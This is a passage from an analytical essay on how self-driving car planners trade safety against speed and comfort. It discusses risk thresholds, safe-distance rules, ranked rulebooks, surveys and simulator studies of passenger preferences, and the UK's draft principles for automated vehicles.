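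A risk threshold allows a car to put safety first and still drive. Any manoeuvre whose risk falls below the limit counts as safe, and the planner can choose among the safe ones by speed, comfort or any other criterion. The designer can then truthfully say that safety comes first.

Someone still has to set the limit on how much risk a self-driving car may take. A stricter limit means slower trips, and a limit of zero means no trips, so anyone who sets it above zero is deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of travelling. Ruling out "unreasonable" risk does not settle what the limit should be. The number is also hard to judge on its own, because small risks add up across a fleet. If each manoeuvre carried a one-in-100-million chance of serious injury, a fleet giving half a million rides a week, with 20 such manoeuvres in each, would seriously injure someone every ten weeks on average.

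A fixed limit on risk also produces odd choices near the limit. Suppose one manoeuvre carries 0.9 of the permitted risk and another carries 0.1, and the riskier one saves a second. The planner takes the riskier one, accepting nine times the danger to save that second. If the riskier manoeuvre instead carries 1.1 times the permitted risk, the planner rejects it, even if the alternative is a 20-minute wait. Hardly anyone would ignore differences in risk below a limit but refuse to exceed that limit for any benefit.

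Designers can soften this by adding a duty to keep reducing the risk below the limit wherever the burden of doing so is reasonable. British health and safety law works roughly like that, requiring employers to make risks as low as is "reasonably practicable". This is more sensible than a bare threshold, and it makes designers consider the exchange rate explicitly again, because nobody can tell whether a burden is reasonable without comparing it with the risk.

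### Safe-distance rules

Another approach replaces risk estimates with rules that an inspector can check. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They aim for a car that never causes a crash. They accept that no car can guarantee avoiding every crash, since a car with traffic on all sides has nowhere to go if another car swerves into it. The rules require the car to keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, not insist on right of way when others don't yield, be careful where the view is poor, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

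The best-known rule sets the gap to the vehicle ahead by imagining a bad case. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The AV keeps accelerating until it has reacted, and then brakes, though not necessarily at full strength. If it still stops in time, the gap was safe:

safe gap = v₂t + ½at² + (v₂ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₁² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, v₂ is the AV's speed, and t is the AV's reaction time. The AV might accelerate at up to a before reacting and will then brake at b or more, while the vehicle ahead might brake at up to B.

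Given those values, the guarantee follows mathematically, so the trade-off lies in choosing them. For example, both vehicles might be travelling at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the designer assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake at 8 metres per second squared and the AV will manage only 4, the safe gap is 23 metres. If the designer assumes that both brake at 6, it is just under 10 metres. If the vehicle ahead might stop dead, as it would on hitting a lorry, the last term disappears and the 23-metre gap grows to 35 metres.

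The most cautious assumptions are the safest in theory, but in city traffic other drivers will move into a 35-metre gap. The AV then has to drop back, and another driver moves into the new gap. Mobileye's engineers knew this and wanted rules that would not make the car overly defensive, with regulators setting the values in those rules. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but regulators then have to decide which dangers are too unlikely to plan for. That decision depends partly on how slow and hesitant a car people will tolerate.

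The hidden crossing requires similar assumptions. The car can't plan for a person who might sprint out of any gap at any speed, so the designer has to assume a maximum reasonable speed for anyone the car can't see. A car that follows the rules can still hit a child who runs faster than that, and under the rules it would not be to blame.

### Ranked rules

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues at the AV company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks", which come closer to what people seem to mean by putting safety first than a threshold or a safe-distance formula does. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule scores every possible drive by how much the drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. The planner looks for the drive that violates the highest rule least, and uses lower rules only to break ties on higher ones.

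For the car behind the cyclist, a short rulebook might be:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres.
3. Don't cross the solid line.
4. Don't delay the passenger.

Following the cyclist breaks only the fourth rule, while crossing the line breaks the third, so the car keeps following however long it takes. If the designer swaps the last two rules, the car crosses the line even to save one second. No ordering of these four rules makes the car wait for a while and then cross. To get that, the designer has to add a rule above the one about the line, such as "don't hold up the passenger for more than five minutes". The five minutes set how much delay justifies crossing the line, just as they did in the cost function with invented weights.

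The top rule has a similar problem. If its violation score were the probability of hitting someone, even a tiny difference in that probability would override every lower rule, and the car would again stay parked. So the designer has to score the rule so that many drives tie at zero, for instance by again setting a threshold and counting only collisions whose estimated probability exceeds it.

Censi and colleagues let designers leave two rules unranked to record that nobody has decided between them. But when those rules conflict on the road, the planner will still do something. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by taking a weighted sum of their scores.

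Rulebooks are still useful. In a plain weighted sum, enough small gains in comfort could outweigh a serious danger, and a ranking prevents that. Members of the public can also read a ranked list much more easily than a table of coefficients, and object that keeping to the line shouldn't rank above leaving the cyclist space. But a reader who sees safety at the top of the list would have to read the individual rules to find out how much safety the car gives up for speed.

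### Who carries the risk

A designer who cared only about safety would still have to decide whose safety to prioritize. Moving a car half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room doesn't change when the passenger arrives, but it brings the car closer to whatever is on the left.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 Germans to make this choice. Each person saw one picture of an AV driving between two other road users and could slide the AV to any of 99 positions. The chance of a crash was very small but grew quickly as the AV got closer to either side, so the middle position gave the fewest crashes overall. Any crash would kill everyone involved. The pictures varied in how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether the right-hand neighbour was a cyclist, and whether the respondent was riding in the AV.

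An invented example shows how moving away from the middle can reduce deaths while causing more crashes. Suppose an empty AV is driving between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right. In the middle, it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car and killing everyone inside. Over a million such journeys, it would crash twice and kill six people on average. If it moves a little to the right, the chance of hitting the car on the left might fall to 0.6 in a million and the chance of hitting the one on the right might rise to 1.6 in a million. It would then average 2.2 crashes per million journeys but only 4.6 deaths.

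On average, respondents moved the AV away from the car with more people in it, but only by about two of the 99 steps for each extra person. Respondents who imagined themselves inside the AV made much the same choices as those looking at an empty one, although leaving the middle raised their own risk. They might not have understood this, so Krügel and Uhl invited some respondents back and asked where the AV was least likely to crash. Of 108 people, 99 correctly chose the middle.

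In the larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) gave almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries choices about lane position. In every country, the vast majority weighed the chance of a crash against how bad it would be, rather than simply minimising the chance. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. The conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found between the car people approve of and the car they would buy disappeared in all eight.

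This agreement is striking because the Moral Machine had divided the world into three clusters. It may partly reflect what the questions left out, since lane position involves no choice between men and women or between doctors and criminals. Still, those comparisons matter little for a planner, which must constantly weigh likelihood against severity.

The eight-country study also found that people gave cyclists no more room than their greater vulnerability would justify. In the German survey, every crash was equally fatal, so vulnerability made no difference. Respondents there had given cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

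Respondents gave up very little in these experiments. The risk to them was tiny and imaginary, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the German experiment with people who lose real money when "their" car crashes. Respondents also did not have to give up any time, so although the results show a good deal about how people would share out risk, they do not show how much risk people would accept to arrive sooner.

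Planner software can already make this kind of choice. Krügel and Uhl point to patents from Google and later Waymo that describe scoring each action by multiplying the size of every possible harm by its probability and adding up the results, with harms to pedestrians included. The patents leave open who decides how large each harm is. (A patent also doesn't show that a company uses the method in its cars.)

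*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared a selfish planner, which counts only the AV's own risk, with one that also counts other people's. Considering everybody lowered the planner's risk score for each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the AV's own by 7% to 9%. An altruistic setting did worst because it put so much of the risk on the AV. Considering everybody seems like a good trade-off, and the German and international respondents would probably accept it. A company whose customers are all inside the car might be reluctant, since they would bear the added risk.

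### When to break a traffic rule

People who say that safety comes first often add that the car should obey the law. The 18 experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed were less strict about this. The researchers showed them a video of the cyclist and the double yellow line, asked what would happen next and why, and separated their predictions from their opinions about what the car should do.

Experts who predicted that the AV would stay behind the cyclist mostly reasoned that its makers program it to obey traffic law and that overtaking is risky. But only one expert, the only specialist in AV law, said that it *should* stay behind. At least six thought it should overtake, even across the double line, citing the traffic building up behind, the extra emissions, the passenger's frustration and the stress for a cyclist with a car close behind. Another expert said that a car that stayed behind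 when the opposite lane was empty would look "stupid" to human drivers.

Some experts cited safety as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others cited it as a reason to stop holding up traffic, since a slow queue creates its own dangers. So two people can agree that safety comes first and still want the car to do opposite things. They disagree about facts, such as how likely a driver in the queue is to try something rash, and a survey of values won't resolve that disagreement.

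The experts were willing to let AVs break traffic law only in some cases, and it is hard to state a rule for which ones. The expert who wanted AVs to match the speed of traffic rather than the posted limit also favoured crossing the double line, but wanted AVs to follow the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. All three answers make sense if AVs should break the law only when doing so makes the road safer or keeps traffic moving, but a planner would need to recognise those cases. Whether crossing the line is illegal also depends on local law. One expert pointed out that British drivers may cross it to pass a cyclist going about 10 miles an hour or slower, so an AV there would not have to choose between obeying the law and passing.

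Several experts avoided the difficulty by having the person in the car take the wheel and overtake, but this does not help in a driverless taxi.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. An AV should always prioritise safety. It should do the practical thing when strict obedience to the law would conflict with concerns such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided safety is "fully maintained". And it should obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions when a rule conflicts with something more important.

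The second guideline doesn't work if taken literally. Moving into the opposite lane nearly always changes somebody's risk a little, so an AV that had to maintain safety fully would almost never do it. The guideline makes sense only if "fully maintained" means "still safe enough", which someone then has to define. The evidence for the experts' preferences is also weaker than the evidence for their predictions, because the main question was about what the AV would do, and only some experts volunteered an opinion about what it should do.

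Some versions of the scene are much easier. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) tested a planner called EthicAR on a road where a car follows a cyclist and dense traffic fills the opposite lane. EthicAR kept its distance and didn't try to pass. Safety, manners and probably the law all favour waiting there, and only the passenger's schedule counts against it. When the opposite lane is empty, as in the video, the reasons conflict and the designer has to choose between them.

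### Driving styles and sudden stops

Companies already make these choices, and some let customers make part of the decision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision in ordinary customer cars, lets the person supervising it select a driving style. In October 2025, Tesla announced a style named "Mad Max" in its release notes, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry", the next style down. Other styles are slower and more cautious. If one style is safest, and safety always comes first, there is no reason to offer the rest. Tesla could return to the threshold argument and reply that every style is safe enough.

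A regulator may set a different limit, as one did for an earlier set of driving styles. In two of those styles, the car would roll through some stop signs. According to Tesla's 2022 recall notice, it did so only at up to 5.6 miles an hour and only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same. The American road safety regulator said the feature could increase the risk of a crash, according to news coverage cited in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and Tesla disabled it.

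Waymo has made a similar adjustment for its whole fleet. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's robotaxis, long known for driving patiently, had begun to drive more like the people around them. Waymo told the newspaper that it wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones got in the way on busy streets. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) gives a more general reason for such changes. Developers have traditionally concentrated on safety, efficiency, comfort and energy use, but a car in mixed traffic also has to behave as human drivers expect. An assertive car may therefore be safer than a timid one in some places. Quicker trips also benefit customers and the company, so an outsider would find it hard to tell how much of the change was for safety.

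Hard braking is the clearest example of a conflict between safety goals, because it can prevent a crash but injure the people in the car. On 27 August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on the US workplace safety agency's injury records for people who sit in AVs during testing for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to Richman's (2026) summary of the report, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, sudden braking and swerving led to at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One unexplained stop in Phoenix kept a driver off work for more than 150 days.

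These figures show that braking, which looks like the safe choice from outside the car, can hurt the people in it. Without the number of miles driven, they don't show how often such injuries happen, and test cars may run software that isn't ready for passengers. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July, often because the system had detected something that wasn't there.

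A planner can't avoid such mistakes entirely, because it never knows for certain what is in front of it. Let p be the probability that the shape ahead is a person whom the car will otherwise hit, H the harm of hitting them, and B the expected harm to passengers, and to anyone close behind, from braking hard. Braking does less harm overall when

p × H > B

Suppose hitting a person does a thousand times as much harm as braking hard. The car should then brake hard whenever the chance that a person is in its path is above one in a thousand. Nearly all of its emergency stops could be for plastic bags and shadows, and each would risk injuring the passengers. A higher threshold would reduce that risk, but the car would sometimes fail to brake for a person. Putting safety first doesn't settle which threshold to use, because either choice puts someone at risk.

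Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but braking hard for a real hazard could still injure people in the car. In one incident Richman describes, a Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Few people would want it to have braked less. It might have stopped more gently at a lower speed, but then it would have to drive more slowly past every place where children might run out.

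## When stated preferences and reactions differ

Most people who tell pollsters that AVs should drive carefully have never ridden in one. Engineers who act on that answer assume that these people would enjoy a careful ride and choose it over a quicker one when late for work. Researchers have rarely tested this assumption directly. The closest evidence comes from simulators and a few rides in real traffic.

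### Passengers of their own driving

One way to personalise an AV is to have it drive like its owner. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want that. Fifteen students, most aged 18 to 24, drove a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four of the same traffic situations, such as changing lanes to get round a slow car and turning left at traffic lights.

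Each student experienced every situation in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's driving and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles to make it harder to recognise.

Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each drive was from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through turns. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Yet in each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. Many were mistaken, since 46% to 67% failed to pick out their own driving.

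The result is less solid than it sounds. The difference between preferred and actual style was statistically clear in only two of the four situations. In one of the others, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and on average the group preferred a bolder style than its own. One of them complained that the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", when it was replaying that student's own driving. The statistical test also treated several answers from the same student as independent, which overstates the strength of evidence from only 15 people.

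It is also unclear whether the students preferred a ride because they recognised their own style, or enjoyed the ride first and then assumed the style was their own. The second explanation is easy to believe, since Shariff and colleagues' respondents thought most accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Either way, a student who asked for a car that "drives like me" and got one might well be disappointed.

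Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a similar test in Germany with a simulator that moves. Of 42 people who started, ten dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 steered along a winding country road while the researchers secretly recorded them, and then rode along it in four styles. They rated the comfort of each ride out of 10:

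| Style | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.9 |
| The participant's own steering | 7.1 |
| Sporty | 5.8 |

Only 18% of participants clearly recognised their own driving. The replays reproduced people's every clumsy correction in an unfamiliar machine, so they may have rated the replays low partly because of bad steering rather than because they disliked the style. Haselberger and colleagues also found that earlier studies disagree about whether people prefer their own style. Studies agree more that passengers like a fairly gentle ride and dislike an aggressive one.

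The passive car moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming lorries, and its passengers stayed about as relaxed as they were on an empty stretch of road. With the other three driving styles, passengers became less relaxed when a lorry approached. But only 15% of participants said they had clearly noticed any difference in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic. If a questionnaire had asked them to list everything they wanted from the car, most would probably not have mentioned moving away from lorries.

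### Riders who assume the car is safe

Some people do ask for aggressive driving. In *Drive Right*, Qiao, Sun and colleagues (2022) had 36 people, mostly students, ride in a simulated AV using a virtual-reality headset. On the highway, they could switch between cautious, normal and aggressive driving. About half wanted to keep all three settings so they could choose based on how rushed and how safe they felt. Others liked having the choice but expected to use the aggressive setting almost every time. The rest wanted only the aggressive setting, asking "why not drive as fast as you can?" if the car's designers had put safety first.

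These participants may care about safety as much as Basu and colleagues' students did. They assumed that the engineers had dealt with safety and that injury risk was the same in every setting, so they had a good reason to pick the fastest. That assumption is true in a simulator but could be false on a real highway. An engineer who took their choice as evidence that safety has a low weight in their cost function would be making a serious mistake. The participants also sat in a chair that couldn't throw them forward when the car braked, so they may have underestimated how unpleasant the aggressive setting would be.

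Riding in a real vehicle solves that problem, but passengers react to more than the driving. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, took 36 people on eight-minute rides in a self-driving shuttle in ordinary traffic. Half of them could see a display of the shuttle's driving data. That half found the ride more enjoyable and easier to use, and felt more in control, although both groups travelled the same route. So if passengers say they dislike a ride, the engineer can't tell from that rating alone whether to change the planner or the screen.

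### Text, drawings and virtual reality

Researchers can't test people's reactions in real crashes, so they have tried making hypothetical crashes more vivid. In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10% of people approved of pushing when they read about it, but participants in virtual reality pushed in up to 70% of trials. In the standard version, where people can divert the trolley instead, about 90% do so in both text and virtual reality.

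Results from traffic dilemmas seem to be more like those from the standard version. In Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues' (2017) *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, participants drove a virtual car and chose between two lanes containing people of different ages and groups of different sizes. They mostly behaved as utilitarians would, keeping overall harm low. This broadly matches what people say in surveys, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show what effect virtual reality had.

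Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) made the comparison properly in *How does the method change what we measure?* In the first of two experiments, 85 people chose which of two obstacles to spare, sometimes in a realistic street scene and sometimes with the obstacles described in words. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second experiment, 93 people made similar choices in a headset, with either about four seconds or less than two to decide.

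The method made little difference. Across both experiments, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10% of the time. But in the second experiment, people spared the elderly more often in the realistic scene, perhaps because the word "elderly" draws attention to age or because the figures on screen didn't look very old. Age also affected choices less when people had less than two seconds to decide, probably because they made more mistakes.

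The format had a larger effect when people rated values instead of choosing victims. For Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, 103 students saw traffic scenes as simple drawings and 101 saw them as 3D animations, with a written description in both cases. They rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each attribute was to the car's decision. In a low-danger scene designed to test how much people care about damage to the car, the two groups ranked the attributes in opposite orders:

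| | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to people | 2.66 | 3.38 |
| Damage to the car | 3.81 | 3.11 |

A designer would conclude from the drawings that the car's bodywork matters more in such a scene than people's injuries, but from the animations that the injuries matter more.

However, the students' values may not have changed. They correctly classed the animated low-danger scenes as low-danger in half of their answers, compared with 60% for the drawings. If the animations made a collision look more likely, it was reasonable to care more about injuries. The animations also added colour, depth and movement together, and Gros and colleagues tested the two groups about a year apart, so it is hard to know what caused the difference.

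*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* is more critical of surveys, concluding that their results "cannot be trusted at face value". Its participants saw still images, and seeing the dilemma from a pedestrian's point of view made no difference to their responses. In an earlier virtual-reality study, people who saw it from that point of view were more likely to protect themselves. The conclusion seems too strong for a comparison between two separate studies, especially as Sütfeld and colleagues found close agreement when they varied the format themselves. Virtual reality is also an imperfect standard for judging surveys, since people in a headset know that nobody will die.

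### Why answers and reactions might differ

One possible explanation is that people have settled preferences about how a car drives but too little insight to describe them, as with the 20 centimetres that the passive car left for lorries. If so, researchers need a better way to measure those preferences than asking people.

Another possible explanation is that people had no settled preference and built one when the researcher asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence for this in 1971. In one of their pairs of bets, the safer bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier one offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet in such pairs but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed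 that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. They later found the same reversals even among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

Something similar could happen with robotaxis. A person might choose a careful car over a quick one, yet offer to pay more for the quick one because five minutes saved is easier to price than a wider gap beside a cyclist. In that case, neither the choice nor the offer would be the person's "real" preference.

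A third explanation is that people answer as citizens but choose as customers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff asked his students about a plan for a Disney ski resort in a California wilderness. Many said they would enjoy visiting it, but nearly all opposed building it. These answers are consistent, because whether a place would be fun to visit and whether it should exist are different questions. Similarly, a commuter running late may want the car to squeeze past a cyclist and still vote for a law that requires it to leave more room.

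The gap between approving of self-sacrificing cars and wanting to buy one fits this explanation well. In their second experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues checked whether people give the citizen's answer just to look good, since it commits them to nothing. They measured how strongly each participant tended to give socially approved answers, and found that this made little or no difference to whom participants spared. Changing someone's role changes their preferences only partly. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes work by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, though most still favoured sacrificing the passenger.

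A single experiment could help separate the three explanations. Participants would first say which driving style they want, then ride in several styles without being told which is which. Afterwards they would both pick a favourite and put a price on each. They would do this once for their own rides and once for a rule that covers every robotaxi in the city. If only one explanation were true, the answers should look like this:

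| | Before and after riding | Picking and pricing | Own ride and citywide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor insight** | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| **Preferences built by the question** | May differ | Differ | May differ |
| **Citizen and customer** | Agree | Agree | Differ |

The researchers would also need to repeat the rides a few weeks later. If people's answers changed after the first ride and then stayed the same, they probably learned what they like. If their answers kept changing, they may not have stable preferences.

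None of the driving studies above did all of this. Basu and colleagues come closest to showing poor insight, but they showed only that people don't know how they drive. They didn't ask the students beforehand how they would like to be driven. Gros and colleagues' results with drawings and animations are consistent with people forming a preference in response to the question, but also with the simpler explanation that the animations looked more dangerous. Probably more than one of the three explanations is true. A rider might know what kind of braking they like, have no settled view about double yellow lines, and think differently about cyclists when voting than when buying a ride.

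### Whether behaviour is the better guide

The case for watching what people do is strongest for comfort. Passengers are the best judges of whether a ride made them tense, they know immediately, and they may react to things they never consciously notice. A company that wants to know how hard its cars should brake in ordinary traffic will learn more from passengers' reactions during rides than from questionnaires. Gros and colleagues likewise say that the weights from their choice experiment need checking against real behaviour or realistic simulations, because people may choose differently when the choice is hypothetical.

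Behaviour is a much worse guide to how much risk people will accept. Suppose an assertive driving style saves a minute on each ride but raises the chance of seriously injuring someone from one in 10 million rides to two in 10 million. Someone who took two rides a day for 40 years would have about a 0.3% chance of being in a ride that caused one of the extra injuries. Nearly every rider would therefore experience only the time saved. They would rate the assertive style higher, and the company could sincerely report that its customers prefer it. Across a fleet giving half a million rides a week, the change would seriously injure two or three more people a year. The ratings wouldn't show whether riders accept those injuries, because riders didn't know about the trade-off. A survey could at least give them the figures and ask whether they would accept the added risk to save the time.

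Choices also depend on the options available. Riders in London can accept or refuse one of Wayve's cars, but they can't choose how it drives. When a car does offer several driving styles, a rider who never changes the setting may not have found the menu. If the company makes "assertive" the default, that style will look popular because riders keep it out of habit.

Time pressure also affects what people choose. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* cites a simulator study in which people had about two seconds to react, and only 43% chose the option that saved more lives. In the paper's own experiment, with 31 undergraduates, participants chose that option more often when they had more time. Hurried choices are therefore weak evidence of what people value.

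Sütfeld and colleagues argued in 2017 that a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same context, since moral judgement depends heavily on context. Their experiment also showed that severe time pressure makes people's decisions less consistent, which they treated as a reason to let software decide. These two points are in tension because panic is part of a driver's context but not a car's. There is therefore no reason for a car to copy human behaviour that comes from panic.

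The most serious objection to relying on riders' choices is that bystanders have no choice. A cyclist can't decline to be overtaken by a particular company's cars, and if the cyclist gives up and takes the bus, the company's data will show a road with fewer conflicts. Pedestrians reveal a little about their preferences when they hesitate at a crossing or jump back from one, but a planner that treated every waiting pedestrian as happy to wait would drive inconsiderately. Riders' choices can settle how a ride should feel to them, but not how much danger or inconvenience they may impose on other people.

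### Trial rides and deliberation

Trial rides should help most when people have poor insight into their own preferences. They work best when people can react during the ride, because an overall rating at the end mixes good moments with bad ones. Schneider and colleagues built a phone app that lets passengers tap simple faces to record how pleasant, exciting and under control the ride feels. The app sends each tap to the vehicle, so researchers can match it to what the car was doing.

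A trial ride can also mislead. In the *Drive Right* study, average trust in AVs rose from 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5 after the simulated drives, and perceived risk fell from 3.4 to 3.0. Qiao and colleagues count this as a success, but they had no control group, and their simulator was designed to improve people's opinion of AVs. A few uneventful trips show people what a safe ride feels like but give almost no evidence about how often the car crashes, and someone reassured by them may start asking for the aggressive setting. Volunteers for such trials also tend to like new technology. Schneider and colleagues use a questionnaire to sort participants into four groups, from "rejectors" to "enthusiasts", so they can check whether a result holds beyond the enthusiasts.

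Trials should also cover the experience of people outside the car. Researchers could have the same participants ride in the AV, cycle in front of it on a closed track and wait for it at a crossing. Participants may change their minds about how closely the car should follow a cyclist after it has followed them.

Deliberation suits questions about rules, because participants can look at risk figures and hear from people whom the rule would affect. It can also help when people have no settled view. In Britain's 2026 workshops on AV safety, most of the change in opinion came from participants who had been unsure. But people can't learn how a hard stop feels by discussing it. And if the way researchers ask questions partly shapes preferences, the facilitators' choice of experts, examples and graphs helps shape them too. Researchers could measure this effect by running the same session with different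 facilitators and materials.

When someone's answers conflict, a facilitator can point this out and ask which answers they stand by. A person who picked the careful car but offered more money for the quick one might decide that the offer was a mistake. A commuter who wants to squeeze past cyclists and also wants a law against it may stand by both. A city could respect both by setting the minimum gap for passing cyclists through a public process and letting riders choose how briskly the car drives within that limit. The commuter would still sometimes be annoyed at being stuck behind a bicycle because of a rule they supported.

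## Why a list of values cannot be assumed complete

A city that sets a minimum gap for passing cyclists, and lets riders choose how briskly the car drives within that limit, has settled two questions that somebody thought to ask. Its cars will still get into situations where the answers don't help, for one of three reasons:

- People care about something that isn't on the designer's list, such as how a cyclist feels with a car close behind.
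- Two things are on the list, but people have no settled view of how much of one is worth giving up for the other.
- Everything relevant is on the list, but the rules for acting on it don't cover a new situation.

Adding a value to the list helps only when one is missing. It can make unsettled trade-offs worse, because designers must weigh each new value against all the others. Six values make 15 pairs, and a seventh adds six more. Adding values also doesn't supply missing rules, since a planner can give enormous weight to obeying the police and still have no rule for what to do when an officer disappears behind a lorry.

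### Two rides that a person can't rank

The philosopher Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) sets out a test, now known as the small-improvement argument, for whether two options are equally good or related in some less familiar way. The test works well on robotaxi rides.

Ride A takes 18 minutes, and the car passes cyclists one metre away. Ride B takes 25 minutes, and the car leaves them two metres. A commuter thinks about both and can't say that either is better. Ride A+ is the same as A but takes 17 and a half minutes, so the commuter prefers it to A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B too. But the commuter still can't choose between A+ and B. So A and B are not equal, and neither is better.

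Philosophers disagree about what to call this. Joseph Raz held that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks we can compare them and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome attributes it to vagueness in the word "better". A more mundane explanation is that the commuter has an exchange rate but doesn't know it. Chang answers this with a choice between the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where it is hard to see what fact the drinker could be missing. Her answer is less convincing for rides, because the commuter may well not know how dangerous a one-metre pass is.

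A designer can measure how wide this gap is without settling the philosophical question. Suppose the commuter picks A whenever it takes less than 14 minutes, picks B whenever A takes more than 22, and has no view in between. The extra metre is then worth somewhere between 3 and 11 minutes. No single weight can express that range, because a cost function always makes one option better or the two exactly equal. A choice experiment would also hide the range, because a logit model would fit one rate near seven minutes and treat the commuter's random answers in the middle as noise.

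Treating "no view" as "either will do" can also leave the commuter worse off. An operator might switch its fleet from A+ to B, and the commuter has no objection. A year later it switches from B to A, and again the commuter can't say that this is worse. But the commuter now has A instead of A+, with a slower trip and the same gap for cyclists.

Participants in the Dutch choice experiment that produced weights for crash outcomes showed some signs of unsettled trade-offs. Most were fairly confident in their answers, but Gros and colleagues report that many doubted whether people who had caused the danger should suffer the worse injuries, and weren't sure how to apply judgements about age consistently. Some said they might answer differently if they saw the same question again. The experiment couldn't measure how common unsettled trade-offs were, because participants who chose the no-action option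 weren't necessarily unable to rank the other two.

### What people would add

After the choices, Gros and colleagues asked the same participants directly whether the six attributes "completely define AV decision-making", and what to add if they didn't. Only 19% said yes, while 48% said maybe and 33% said no.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because "completely" sets a high standard and a cautious student could answer "maybe" without having anything in mind. People's suggestions matter more. According to Gros and colleagues, most comments named things the list already covered in a wider sense, such as injuries to the car's occupants, or things the researchers had removed to keep the experiment simple, such as social status and damage to the car. Many participants also asked for more context, such as the weather. The researchers reply that a car would take such context into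 account when it estimates the attributes.

The history of the list is better evidence that it may be incomplete. Gros and colleagues started from biomedical ethics and moral psychology and revised their attributes over several earlier studies, in which participants suggested environmental harm. In the milder scenarios, going from minimal to high environmental harm lowered an option's score by 0.66, about as much as going from a victim who was fully at fault to one whom someone had pushed (0.68). Even a careful team working from theory had left out an attribute that mattered about as much as one of its original items.

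But environmental harm was also the attribute that participants most often said a car should *never* consider. About 23% said this, while 9% said a car should always consider it. A value that one participant thinks is missing from the list can seem irrelevant to another, so a designer who adds every suggestion will end up with a list that many people reject.

Britain's official list has gaps that its authors know about. The ten principles in the draft that the Department for Transport put out for consultation in June 2026 are that self-driving vehicles should:

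1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the territory where they operate

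The department built most of this list from behaviours that people named in response to its call for evidence and in the public workshops. It sorted these into five themes and wrote one or more principles for each. It then added two principles specific to AVs, on the limits of a vehicle's design and the place where it drives.

The department also considered passenger wellbeing, seatbelt use, explainability (whether anyone can find out why the car did what it did), resistance to cyberattack, software updates, and sharing lessons from incidents. It left these out because, it says, other parts of the regulatory system will handle them. For example, the company that runs a driverless service will need a licence that makes it generally responsible for problems during a journey.

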